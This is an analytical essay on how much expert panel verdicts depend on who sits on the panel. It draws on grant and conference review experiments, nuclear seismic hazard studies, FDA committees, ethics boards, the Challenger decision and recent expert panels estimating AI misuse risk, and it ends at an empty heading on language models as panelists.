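A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well. The application named Albert had preliminary averages of 2.3, 5.0, 4.3 and 3.3, where lower is better. Only the panels with averages of 2.3 and 3.3 discussed it, so the published comparison put the gap before discussion at 1.0 point and left out the two worst averages. Selecting favourable scores makes panels look more alike before discussion than they were. The selection did not limit scores given after discussion, so the gap could grow even if discussion did not tend to make panels disagree more.

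In the published scores, the average gap between panels before discussion is 0.71 points if we count only the panels that went on to discuss an application. If we count every panel that scored it, the average gap is 1.31, the same as after discussion. This comparison isn't quite fair either, since the highest and lowest of four scores tend to be further apart than those of two or three. But it removes most of the reason to think that the panels ended further apart than they began.

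The alphas have the same weakness. Pier and colleagues mention in a note that, for discussed applications only, the between-panel alpha barely changed, from −0.012 before discussion to −0.052 after. Values near zero are also more likely when the cases are similar in quality. The better half of this pool would probably be similar, because the researchers had chosen only applications that the NIH funded either at once or after resubmission.

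They also report that the more the reviewers within panels converged on an application, the more the panels diverged from one another (a correlation of −0.61). This calculation uses 20 data points, but only 12 applications were discussed in two or more panels. The other eight appear to have had a final score from just one panel, so there was no other panel's final score to compare it with.

Still, the gap between panels grew for seven of the 12 applications and shrank for three. Among the panels that discussed the Abel application, it grew from 1.3 to 3.0 points. Averaging alone could not have widened the gap, as the formal models showed. Discussion evidently changed some applications' scores a great deal, but 12 applications are too few to establish that it usually moves panels further apart.

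Pier and colleagues describe an earlier, larger Finnish experiment, in which Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 health research applications. Discussion did not improve the reliability of the reviewers' independent scores. The two experiments give an organiser no reason to expect that a meeting will bring a panel's scores closer to another panel's, though it will probably bring the scores of the panel's own members closer together.

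### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment and reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). In that experiment, the committees agreed to accept 22 papers and reject 101, and disagreed about 43. On average, each committee rejected 49.5 percent of the papers that the other accepted.

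The 2021 repetition covered 882 papers, about five times as many (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Reviewers and their supervisors were divided at random between the two copies of each paper and did not know that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed about 23.0 percent of the papers, while random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1 percent. Again, one committee rejected about half (50.6 percent) of the papers that the other accepted. Kappa is about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.35 for 2021, lower than in the medical replications.

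The figure of 23.0 percent slightly understates the disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the figure counts these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of papers. However, some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee had given them higher scores, which may have created some extra disagreement.

The two committees ranked papers about as differently after discussion as before it. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 at the end, after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. A correlation would not show a change that stretched every committee's scores equally. But because this comparison covers hundreds of papers, it is better evidence than the 12 grant applications against a general tendency for discussion to make panels rank cases differently.

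Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened with stricter or looser standards. Most accepted papers appear at NeurIPS as posters, while a few earn a talk or a "spotlight".

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Reduction in disagreement compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only talks and spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
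| Leaving out posters marked as doubtful | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Adding rejected papers marked as near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

A stricter standard made acceptance less reproducible. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Picking the best few papers from many good ones requires finer distinctions than two committees can make consistently. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that these choices depended on how much a paper would interest a broad audience, which is more subjective than whether it is sound.

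Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical review. Flagging more closely resembles a safety panel's work, since reviewers must pick out the rare case that might do harm. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. The committees agreed on about 96 percent of all papers, nearly always because neither flagged the paper, but kappa was only about 0.11.

### Clear cases and cases near a cut-off

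Much of this disagreement concerns cases that could reasonably go either way. After announcing the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior members of disagreeing committees what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of their responses, these members called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right. Disagreement falls from 23 to 16 percent if a doubtful acceptance counts as consistent with a rejection, and a near miss as consistent with an ordinary acceptance. In Switzerland, too, Heyard, Ott and colleagues describe reliability between reviewers and panels as low, particularly for proposals near the funding line (*A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking*).

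This is what the statistical model of panel effects would predict. Suppose panels' average scores for a case follow a normal distribution around a common value. If that value is exactly at the cut-off, two panels will give opposite verdicts half the time. If it is one standard deviation from the cut-off, they will disagree 27 percent of the time, at two standard deviations about 4 percent, and at three well under 1 percent. A case is clear if it lies far from the cut-off compared with the usual differences between panels. Even noisy panels usually agree on clear cases, and any competent panel should give much the same verdict on an AI model that fails every relevant test.

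It can be hard for a panel to tell whether a case is clear. On 24 of the NeurIPS papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Some disagreements arose because one committee noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. A paper with such an error looks like an easy acceptance to anyone who misses it. Members' confidence and agreement are therefore only weak evidence that a case is clear.

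When a dangerous capability is rare, a second panel is especially likely to disagree with a finding that a model has it. Suppose that 5 percent of AI models have a dangerous capability, and that safety panels make independent errors at the rates estimated for heart panels judging overuse, identifying 68 percent of the dangerous models and correctly clearing 99 percent of the rest. Two panels would agree on 96 percent of models, and when one cleared a model, the other would clear it 98 percent of the time. But when one panel found a model dangerous, the other would agree only 53 percent of the time. In slightly more than half of those disagreements, the model would be dangerous and the second panel would have missed it.

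## Safety boards for reactors, medicines and research on people

In the 1980s, two large studies asked experts how likely damaging earthquakes were at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran the other with money from electric utilities. The experts worked from much the same data, but the two studies reached clearly different conclusions.

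### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

Both studies estimated seismic hazard, the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Some experts judged where earthquakes would start, how often they would happen and how large they could be. Others judged how much shaking an earthquake of a given size would cause at a given distance. Strong earthquakes are rare in this part of the country, so there were few records of them and competent experts could easily disagree.

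The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later examined the dispute. The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, and the mean hazards differed by orders of magnitude.

The median estimates were much closer together, because a few very high estimates can dominate a mean, as they did in the Zurich experiment. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of severe shaking at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 480, far from any of the five estimates.

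One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts accounted for most of the difference between its median hazard estimate and EPRI's at a typical nuclear site. The US Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) compared the two studies' medians for shaking of 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Livermore's median was 1.67 times EPRI's with all five experts included, and 1.06 times without the person listed as expert 5.

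Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (1991) gives figures for one site, a uranium plant. The table shows each study's median estimate of the level of shaking that had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being exceeded.

| Type of shaking | EPRI | Livermore without expert 5 | Livermore with expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration on rock (g) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
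| Peak acceleration on soil (g) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Slow shaking on rock (cm per second) | 6.6 | 14 | 21 |

Expert 5 accounts for more than half of the gap between Livermore's and EPRI's figures for peak acceleration on rock, and for all of it on soil. For slow shaking, expert 5 accounts for only about half of the gap, and Livermore's other four experts would still have put the figure at twice EPRI's.

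DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) based its correction to the two studies on Livermore's results without expert 5. One reviewer, quoted in the same document, estimated that including expert 5 would raise the recommended acceleration by 25 to 40 percent. Dropping an expert after seeing the results makes the conclusion depend on who decides which experts count. In this case, later evidence supported the choice. When Livermore questioned its experts again, expert 5 changed the disputed model and others narrowed their ranges. For the one site DOE checked, the revised mean was closer to the estimate without expert 5.

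### Procedure or science

Livermore compared the studies and at first attributed the gap to technical differences. The studies had used different minimum earthquake sizes and ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The National Research Council pointed out that this did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Livermore later traced the gap to the way organisers had obtained estimates from the experts. Once Livermore accounted for this, the mean hazards differed only by small factors.

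In 1993, NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were procedural. A later summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), describes differences between studies as "commonly due to process rather than technical differences". Experts in earlier studies had spent too little time arguing face to face, and it was often unclear whether they should defend their own theories or weigh everybody's. Some organisers had decided in advance to give all experts equal weight, and experts saw too little of what their estimates implied.

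This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Livermore questioned its experts again after the disagreement with EPRI was well known, so some may have moved towards EPRI's results because of it. The committee chose not to investigate which errors had caused the original disagreement. DOE's *Basis for Recommendations* (1992) adds that analysts had compared the studies in detail at only a few sites, which made it difficult to draw firm general conclusions about the causes.

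Procedure and science are also hard to separate. Expert 5's model was a scientific judgment, but the procedure let it into the average with little challenge from colleagues.

### How the SSHAC process works

The committee's method, now called the SSHAC process, has four levels. Harder and more controversial questions justify the higher ones.

| Level | Who evaluates the evidence | How other experts contribute |
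|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator, who may be one person or a small team | Mainly through their published work |
| 2 | An integrator | The integrator also questions them individually |
| 3 | An integrator | They debate one another in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a facilitator who combines their judgments | They explain and defend their theories to the panel |

The process separates two roles that scientists often mix. A proponent argues for a particular theory, while an evaluator weighs all the theories and judges how credible each one is. Members of a level 4 panel are evaluators, who first give their own assessment and then estimate what the whole scientific community would conclude if everyone in it had seen the same data and joined the same discussions.

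The process tries to remove dependence on the panel by asking its members to represent this wider community's views in the final result instead of their own. If two panels could do this accurately, they would give the same answer even if their members held different opinions.

It also changes what counts as consensus. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four meanings:

1. Everyone accepts the same model or value.
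2. Everyone accepts the same probability distribution.
3. Everyone agrees that one distribution represents the panel as a group.
4. Everyone agrees that one distribution represents the scientific community.

The committee aims for the fourth, which should be the easiest to reach because nobody has to give up a theory. In its trial workshops, ground-motion experts disagreed about which single model they would use. When the organisers let them divide weight among the models, their answers were very similar.

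Asking about the community also helps the facilitator deal with an outlier, someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with good data or reasoning. An expert in one earlier study was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout a region of the country. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this opinion a fifth of the total weight. If even the outlier agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would share the opinion, the facilitator can give it a hundredth instead. In the five-expert example above, this would change the mean from about 1 in 480 to about 1 in 5,000.

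SSHAC gives all panel members the same data, models and arguments, partly so that equal weights will be fair, and does not try to keep their judgments independent. The facilitator also encourages members to explain a colleague's reasoning back to that colleague, whether or not they accept it. Going by the formal models, this should bring the judgments of well-run panels closer together if each panel hears all the important arguments.

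Independent reviewers follow the work from the beginning. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) requires this continuous review at every level and requires the reviewers to document their conclusions in a closing letter. Reviewers can request changes before the study is finished, though the committee admitted that closer involvement makes them somewhat less independent. They don't produce their own estimate, so they may approve a sound study without discovering that another panel would have reached a different answer.

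### The power of the integrator

Even after careful deliberation, an expert panel's conclusion could depend on the person who combines the experts' judgments into a single result. In the National Research Council's *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation* (1995), reviewers of a draft worried that this person, the facilitator, could act as a "super expert" and overrule the panel. They added that having a strong facilitator without clearly stated qualifications contradicted one of SSHAC's criteria for success, that different groups using the method should get comparable results.

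SSHAC's final report answers part of this objection. It rejects the idea of a super-expert, recommends a team of two or three facilitators, and describes the knowledge they need. SSHAC also expects equal weights to be appropriate in most cases. But the facilitators are ultimately responsible for the combined result and may depart from a simple average. In one of the report's examples, two experts disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. The facilitator decides that it matters for some values and not others, then draws a combined curve by judgment, which another facilitator might draw differently.

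The National Research Council praised the careful choice of experts and the skilled handling of their discussions, but in its final review it also objected that the full process was expensive and that the statistics were sometimes more elaborate than the data justified. The reviewers had also asked SSHAC to document how its study of earlier projects had led to its recommendations, and it had not done so.

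The most serious doubt was whether experts can describe the views of the whole informed community. Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how many others agree with them. If panel members do this, two panels with different opinions will also describe the community differently, and the result will still depend partly on who is on the panel, which SSHAC hoped to prevent.

### Did later studies agree better?

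SSHAC counts two sets of results as comparable if their uncertainty ranges overlap. The ranges in this field are broad, so the test is easy to pass. For example, if each study's range extends a factor of five above and below its central estimate, the ranges of two studies will overlap even when their central estimates differ by a factor of ten.

A trial of the process at two plants had mixed results. According to NRC's *Issue 194*, the estimated hazard at Watts Bar was higher than Livermore's revised estimate, while the mean hazard at Vogtle was slightly lower. A follow-up study attributed the increase at Watts Bar to the treatment of local earthquake sources and a modified ground-motion model. The trial used a different procedure as well as different experts, so it was not a clean replication. Testing whether the process reduces the spread between panels would require giving two SSHAC panels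 the same evidence at the same time.

The American nuclear industry and its regulators instead developed a joint model of earthquake sources. Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S* reports that NRC, DOE and EPRI spent four years and $7 million on it. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, it replaced the models that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. A shared model saves plant owners and regulators from arguing over rival figures, but it also removes the second estimate that had revealed their disagreement.

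For one safety review, the NRC repeated its calculations with three sets of hazard estimates, from EPRI in 1989, Livermore in 1994 and work based on the US Geological Survey in 2008. This shows whether the choice of study would change a decision, even if nobody knows which study is right.

### Voting on medicines

Committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide evidence about a smaller part of the process, the final vote. They consider questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Until 2007, members commonly voted aloud in turn, which can produce an information cascade. The FDA was concerned that early votes might influence later ones, so members now vote simultaneously, often by pressing a button, and then state their votes and explain their reasons.

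The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord examined the committees' voting records in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019) and found evidence of herding when members voted in turn. They used a statistical model to separate a willingness to follow earlier votes from herding that changes a vote, because a member who is ready to follow colleagues will often agree with them anyway.

The order of the votes is better evidence of herding than the number of unanimous votes before and after the change. If members follow one another, later voters should side with the majority so far more often than their own assessments would lead them to. Counting unanimous votes could not measure herding by itself, because the committees were considering different drugs, and a series of obviously useful medicines would produce unanimity under either rule.

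Voting in turn didn't always lead to a cascade. In February 2005, after three days of meetings about painkillers linked to heart attacks, a committee voted 17 to 15 to allow Vioxx back on sale. The pure cascade model would almost never produce such an even split. Members had heard one another's reasons as well as their votes, and many evidently stuck to their own judgment.

The result depended on who voted. The *New York Times* reported that ten of the committee's 32 members had ties to the drugs' manufacturers, and that nine of the ten had supported Vioxx. Without them, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against the drug. Their votes also changed the majority on a second painkiller, Bextra.

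This was an unusually close case. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing members with financial conflicts would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any of the meetings. Like the grant and conference panels, drug committees are most sensitive to a change of membership when a case is near the cut-off.

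Simultaneous voting, like a secret ballot, does not remove influences that come before the vote. Comparing regulators' decisions gives some idea of how much the result of the entire process depends on the group. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues (2020) looked at 107 applications that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency had considered between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on approval in 91 to 98 percent of cases. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because regulators approve most of the applications that reach a decision. If each agency approved 90 percent of them, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, and 91 percent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.5. The agencies also exchange information and sometimes receive different data, so they are not fully independent panels judging identical evidence.

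### One protocol and many ethics boards

Research ethics boards come closer to a true replication. In the United States, a study at thirty hospitals often needed approval from thirty local boards, which all read essentially the same research plan. This system showed how comparable boards handled the same case, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

Lee Green and colleagues (2006) reported seeking approval for a low-risk observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a shortened review, 31 required full board review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days.

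Boards at two randomly chosen sites among the 43 would have handled the study differently about 44 percent of the time, but they would have disagreed about whether it could go ahead only about 5 percent of the time. Panels assessing an AI model could likewise agree that a company may release it but require very different safeguards.

The changes a board requires can matter as much as its verdict. Henry Silverman and colleagues (2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same trial in intensive care units. One waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed researchers to enrol prisoners, so a patient's protection depended on the hospital.

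Many other changes were trivial. William Burman and colleagues (2003) examined consent forms from a group of tuberculosis trials and found that local boards typically made more than 40 changes to a form that a central board had already approved. About 85 percent of the changes altered the wording without affecting the meaning. Counting the required changes would therefore exaggerate how much the boards disagreed about ethics.

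In a more controlled study, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz (1982) sent three deliberately flawed protocols to medical school boards and received responses from 22. They found substantial inconsistency in how the boards applied ethical, scientific and consent standards. Because Goldman and Katz knew the flaws, they could check whether the boards noticed them as well as whether the boards agreed.

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American research ethics boards in 2011. The studies documented wide variation in the boards' procedures and decisions but offered little evidence about how well the boards protected participants, so we can't tell whether the stricter boards prevented harm or only caused delay.

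Some variation between boards may be reasonable. Local boards know their patients and hospitals, and Sarah Edwards and colleagues have argued that careful people can reach different moral judgments about the same research. These reasons justify disagreement about how much risk is acceptable better than they justify disagreement about whether a consent form contains a required warning.

Since 2018, the US National Institutes of Health has generally required a single board to review each multi-site study it funds in the United States. This reduces delay and protects participants more consistently across sites. But using only one board hides disagreements, as the joint earthquake model does, and the verdict may depend as much as before on which board is chosen.

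### The Challenger launch

Accident investigations describe deliberation in much more detail, but they usually concern one group and one decision. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked for time to confer privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

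Many people see this as a case of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group's tendency to put agreement ahead of critical thought. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer (1989) coded passages from the official investigation and found that more of them fitted the theory than contradicted it. Managers had pressured dissenters, and the final recommendation concealed the engineers' continuing objections.

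The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, they treated the flight as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By the night of the meeting, NASA's rules and habits required the engineers to prove that launching was unsafe, and their data did not meet that standard. The 34 participants were spread over three locations and argued openly, unlike a close-knit group suppressing its doubts.

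The two accounts imply different degrees of panel dependence. If pressure in that meeting was decisive, another group of NASA and Thiokol staff might well have delayed the launch. If years of shared experience had changed what everyone regarded as an acceptable risk, another group from the same organisations would probably have approved it too, and panel dependence would have been low even though the decision was disastrous. Both accounts may be partly right, and the record of one meeting is not enough to determine how much pressure and shared experience each contributed.

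Collecting more case histories of failure would not solve this problem. Investigators choose these cases because they ended badly, so they seldom look as closely for pressure and silence in meetings whose decisions turned out well. If signs of groupthink appeared in 80 percent of disasters and also in 80 percent of successful decisions, they wouldn't help to predict failure. NASA had approved 24 earlier shuttle flights, some with known O-ring problems, and all of them had returned. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Most importantly, there is almost never a second panel that judged the same evidence without contact with the first.

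Carter Racing, a classroom exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, provides a rough substitute. It disguises the launch as a decision about whether to race a car with an unreliable engine on a cold day. Groups of students usually choose to race. Like the participants in the original meeting, they tend to look only at the occasions when something went wrong, which show no clear link with temperature. In the full shuttle record, O-rings had suffered heat damage on only three of the 20 flights launched at 66 degrees Fahrenheit (19 degrees Celsius) or above, but on all four launched at 63 degrees (17 degrees Celsius) or below. The students face none of NASA's pressures and have no history of accepting damaged seals, so their agreement suggests that omitting part of the data can mislead many separate groups in the same way.

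## Panels that estimated AI risk from the same evidence

In a 2025 pilot study by Murray and colleagues, two groups of cybersecurity experts read the same AI test results and estimated the same risk. Investigators of the Challenger launch could not compare panels this way because they had only one. The groups in the pilot were very small, but Murray and colleagues published the individual estimates from before and after each discussion, so readers can trace how the groups came to disagree.

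### Two groups and five hacking exercises

The experts imagined a criminal gang that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs malware that will work there. Forecasters in another study had put the gang's chance of success at 25 percent without AI. The experts estimated how much higher that chance would be if the gang had a language model. They did this for five hypothetical models of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest exercise it could solve from the Cybench benchmark.

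All this took place in a two-hour online workshop. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write a first estimate. They then spent five minutes looking at the other estimates in their group and discussing them with a moderator. They had another two and a half minutes to write a final estimate, which didn't have to agree with anyone else's.

Nine experts took part. Two left halfway through, and Murray and colleagues dropped the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five, three in group A and two in group B, gave estimates for all five exercises. The table gives their average estimates in percent.

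| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Group A, first → final | Group B, first → final | Gap, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7 → 28.0 | 25.3 → 25.5 | 5.4 → 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 44.0 → 41.7 | 28.5 → 27.5 | 15.5 → 14.2 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0 → 39.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7 → 58.3 | 33.5 → 33.0 | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0 → 71.7 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 32.5 → 33.7 |

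For a model that could solve the hardest exercise, group A put the gang's chance of success at about 72 percent and group B at 38 percent. The baseline was 25 percent, so group A thought the model would add 47 percentage points and group B thought it would add 13.

The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems at once. It also thought that few criminals know how to get good results from a language model. Both arguments are reasonable, like those that persuaded the two imaginary panels of biologists, and neither group had to make a mistake to reach its conclusion.

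In the fourth exercise, the estimates in group A went from 55, 40 and 60 to 60, 55 and 60. Those in group B went from 35 and 32 to 33 and 33. The estimates converged within each group, with the range falling from 20 points to 5 in group A and from 3 points to 0 in group B, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25.

The expert in group A who moved from 40 to 55 accounts for 5 of the 7 points by which the gap widened. Group A's final average was still below its highest first estimate, so this expert may simply have moved towards two colleagues who were more worried.

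### What drove the groups apart

The fourth exercise was an exception. The gap shrank a little during discussion on the first three exercises and grew by about one point on the fifth. Averaged over all five, it was 16.3 points before discussion and 16.9 after. The five-minute discussions therefore did little, on average, to widen the gap on the exercise the experts were discussing, and most of the gap was already there in the estimates they made before each discussion.

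Only on the first exercise did the experts make their first estimates before any group discussion. By the fifth, they had already discussed four others with the same colleagues. One member of group B, explaining a first estimate of 37 percent, wrote that after the earlier discussion the right question was "is this challenge representative of a real network environment", and the difficulty of the exercise mattered less. This expert had learned a way of reading the evidence from the group and was using it before the next discussion began. Comparing first and final estimates on a single exercise misses this kind of influence.

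The two groups may also have started with different views. On the first exercise, the members of group A began at 30, 35 and 27 percent, and those of group B at 25 and 25.5 percent, so both people in group B were slightly more sceptical than anyone in group A. A random division would have put the two lowest estimates together in the smaller group one time in ten, so this could easily be chance.

The organisers separated experts who worked for the same organisation and gave each group members from both the public and private sectors, so the division was not random. Their method should have made the groups more alike, but nobody can balance two groups of this size on everything that matters.

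A small difference in starting views could have produced a growing gap without any discussion. Someone who thinks hacking exercises reveal little about real attacks will stay close to 25 percent however hard the exercises become, while someone who thinks they reveal a lot will raise their estimate with each harder exercise. The two estimates will be close on the easiest exercise and far apart on the hardest.

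It is less likely that group A had never come across group B's argument. On the second exercise, one member of group A wrote that its program was a "toy" example and that the model would be less effective on more complex ones. On the fourth, the same person thought the exercise had many real-world constraints and was more realistic than the earlier ones. People in both groups therefore thought realism mattered, but the groups disagreed about how realistic the exercises were.

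Some of the gap may come from the wording of the question. Experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or had done so once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions. If each group settled these points differently, the groups were partly answering different questions, and a clearer question would have brought their answers closer.

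Five people in two groups are too few to separate these explanations or to show how far apart such panels usually are. On the hardest exercise, the standard deviation between the two averages is about 24 points, but with only two panels the true figure could be as low as 11. A better test would randomly assign many more experts to several groups and have some groups estimate all five exercises before discussing any of them.

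The result still matters to anyone who relies on a single panel. An organisation that had convened only group B would have reported 38 percent for the hardest exercise, with all members agreeing. If it had convened only group A, it would have reported about 72 percent, with all members within 5 points. If it had promised to act at 50 percent, group A's estimates would have required action on the two hardest exercises and group B's on none.

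Pooling the groups does not solve the problem. The average of all five final estimates for the hardest exercise is 58 percent, but no expert gave a final estimate between 38 and 70. The average also gives group A more weight because it had three members to group B's two, and it falls to 55 percent if both groups count equally. Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound, and note that this group agreed more closely. But only two people were in that group for the later exercises, and a third group might have given even lower estimates.

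### Where experts differ most

Participants in the pilot study estimated only probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project in which nine experts considered a whole ransomware attack on a small company. They estimated the factors behind the expected yearly damage, from the number of gangs to the cost of a successful attack, at five levels of AI ability. They followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters moderated the discussion.

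All nine experts sat on one panel, so the project cannot measure how much the estimates depend on the panel. The results do suggest that a second panel would be most likely to disagree about quantities (the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage), because the experts' answers varied much more for these than for probabilities. The variation in quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while the variation in probabilities stayed about the same.

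Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while an estimate of the number of gangs, like a jury's dollar award, has no obvious upper limit.

Estimating the total damage means multiplying the three quantities, so variation in them matters a great deal. Suppose a second panel typically differs from the first by a factor of two on each quantity. If these differences are unrelated, the panels' estimates of the total damage will typically differ by a factor of about 3.3. But if one panel has accepted an argument that makes AI look more useful to criminals in general, its estimates may be twice as high on all three, which would make its total eight times the other's.

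The experts' uncertainty ranges did not reliably indicate which estimates were far from the rest. Murray and colleagues reasoned that people whose estimates are far from everyone else's should usually give wider ranges, since they have more reason to doubt themselves. They calculated the correlation between distance and range width for each expert, which averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8.

Some answers looked like oversights. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline, and another gave the same number for every level of AI ability. In a panel of nine, one or two such answers can noticeably shift the average.

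### One panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a very large panel of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. According to MIT's summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, company risk managers and government policymakers. The experts received definitions of the risks and a scale of harm, but no shared set of test results.

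The study was a Delphi survey with three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments and a summary of them. In all, 214 people completed every round.

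For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent to be exactly on the median, although an appendix gives the latter figure as 50. The first requirement was stricter when the median was 5, because only two possible answers were within a point of it, compared with three when the median was 3. Experts still reached consensus on 81 percent of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3.

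Saeri and colleagues did not apply this rule to the severity of the risks, where a single category would have hidden each expert's uncertainty. Experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was. On average, they estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause one by 2030 if organisations took no additional precautions, and a 12 percent chance if organisations took practical, affordable ones.

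The paper reports the experts' final answers, but its main text does not give figures for how far those answers moved between rounds. The survey form may have discouraged changes because it filled in people's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort. At least some experts did argue with their colleagues. One, discussing who is responsible for biased AI, dismissed other commenters' remarks as a "hand-waving argument". The data are public, so other researchers can measure how much the rounds changed people's views.

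The experts were all on one panel, however many took part, and everyone who rated a risk saw the same charts, comments and summary. If the summary happened to emphasize one vivid argument, it could have moved all of them in the same direction, and nobody could tell from their answers.

The published uncertainty ranges leave out differences between panels. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 percent interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. It describes how much the average might change if different individuals had answered, which is small because about 120 people covered this risk. If comparable Delphi panels also differed from one another with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval would run from about 11 to 32 percent. Recruiting ten times as many people into the same panel would then narrow it only to about 12 to 31 percent.

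The true panel effect may well be smaller than that. A survey with hundreds of written comments probably brings out most of the arguments, and nobody can dominate it by talking. If Saeri and colleagues repeated the study with the same recruitment, the new results would probably differ less from the first set than group A's did from group B's.

Differences in how the panels were recruited are a bigger worry. The organisers invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, but only 163 of them completed the survey. Others put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. In forecasting tournaments, AI specialists and superforecasters have given very different answers to related questions.

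Small differences between panels could also change the headline results. Assuming practical precautions, the experts gave five of the 24 risks a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, but all five estimates were 11 or 12 percent. A second panel whose estimates were 3 points lower on average would have put none of them above 10 percent.

### Language models as panelists

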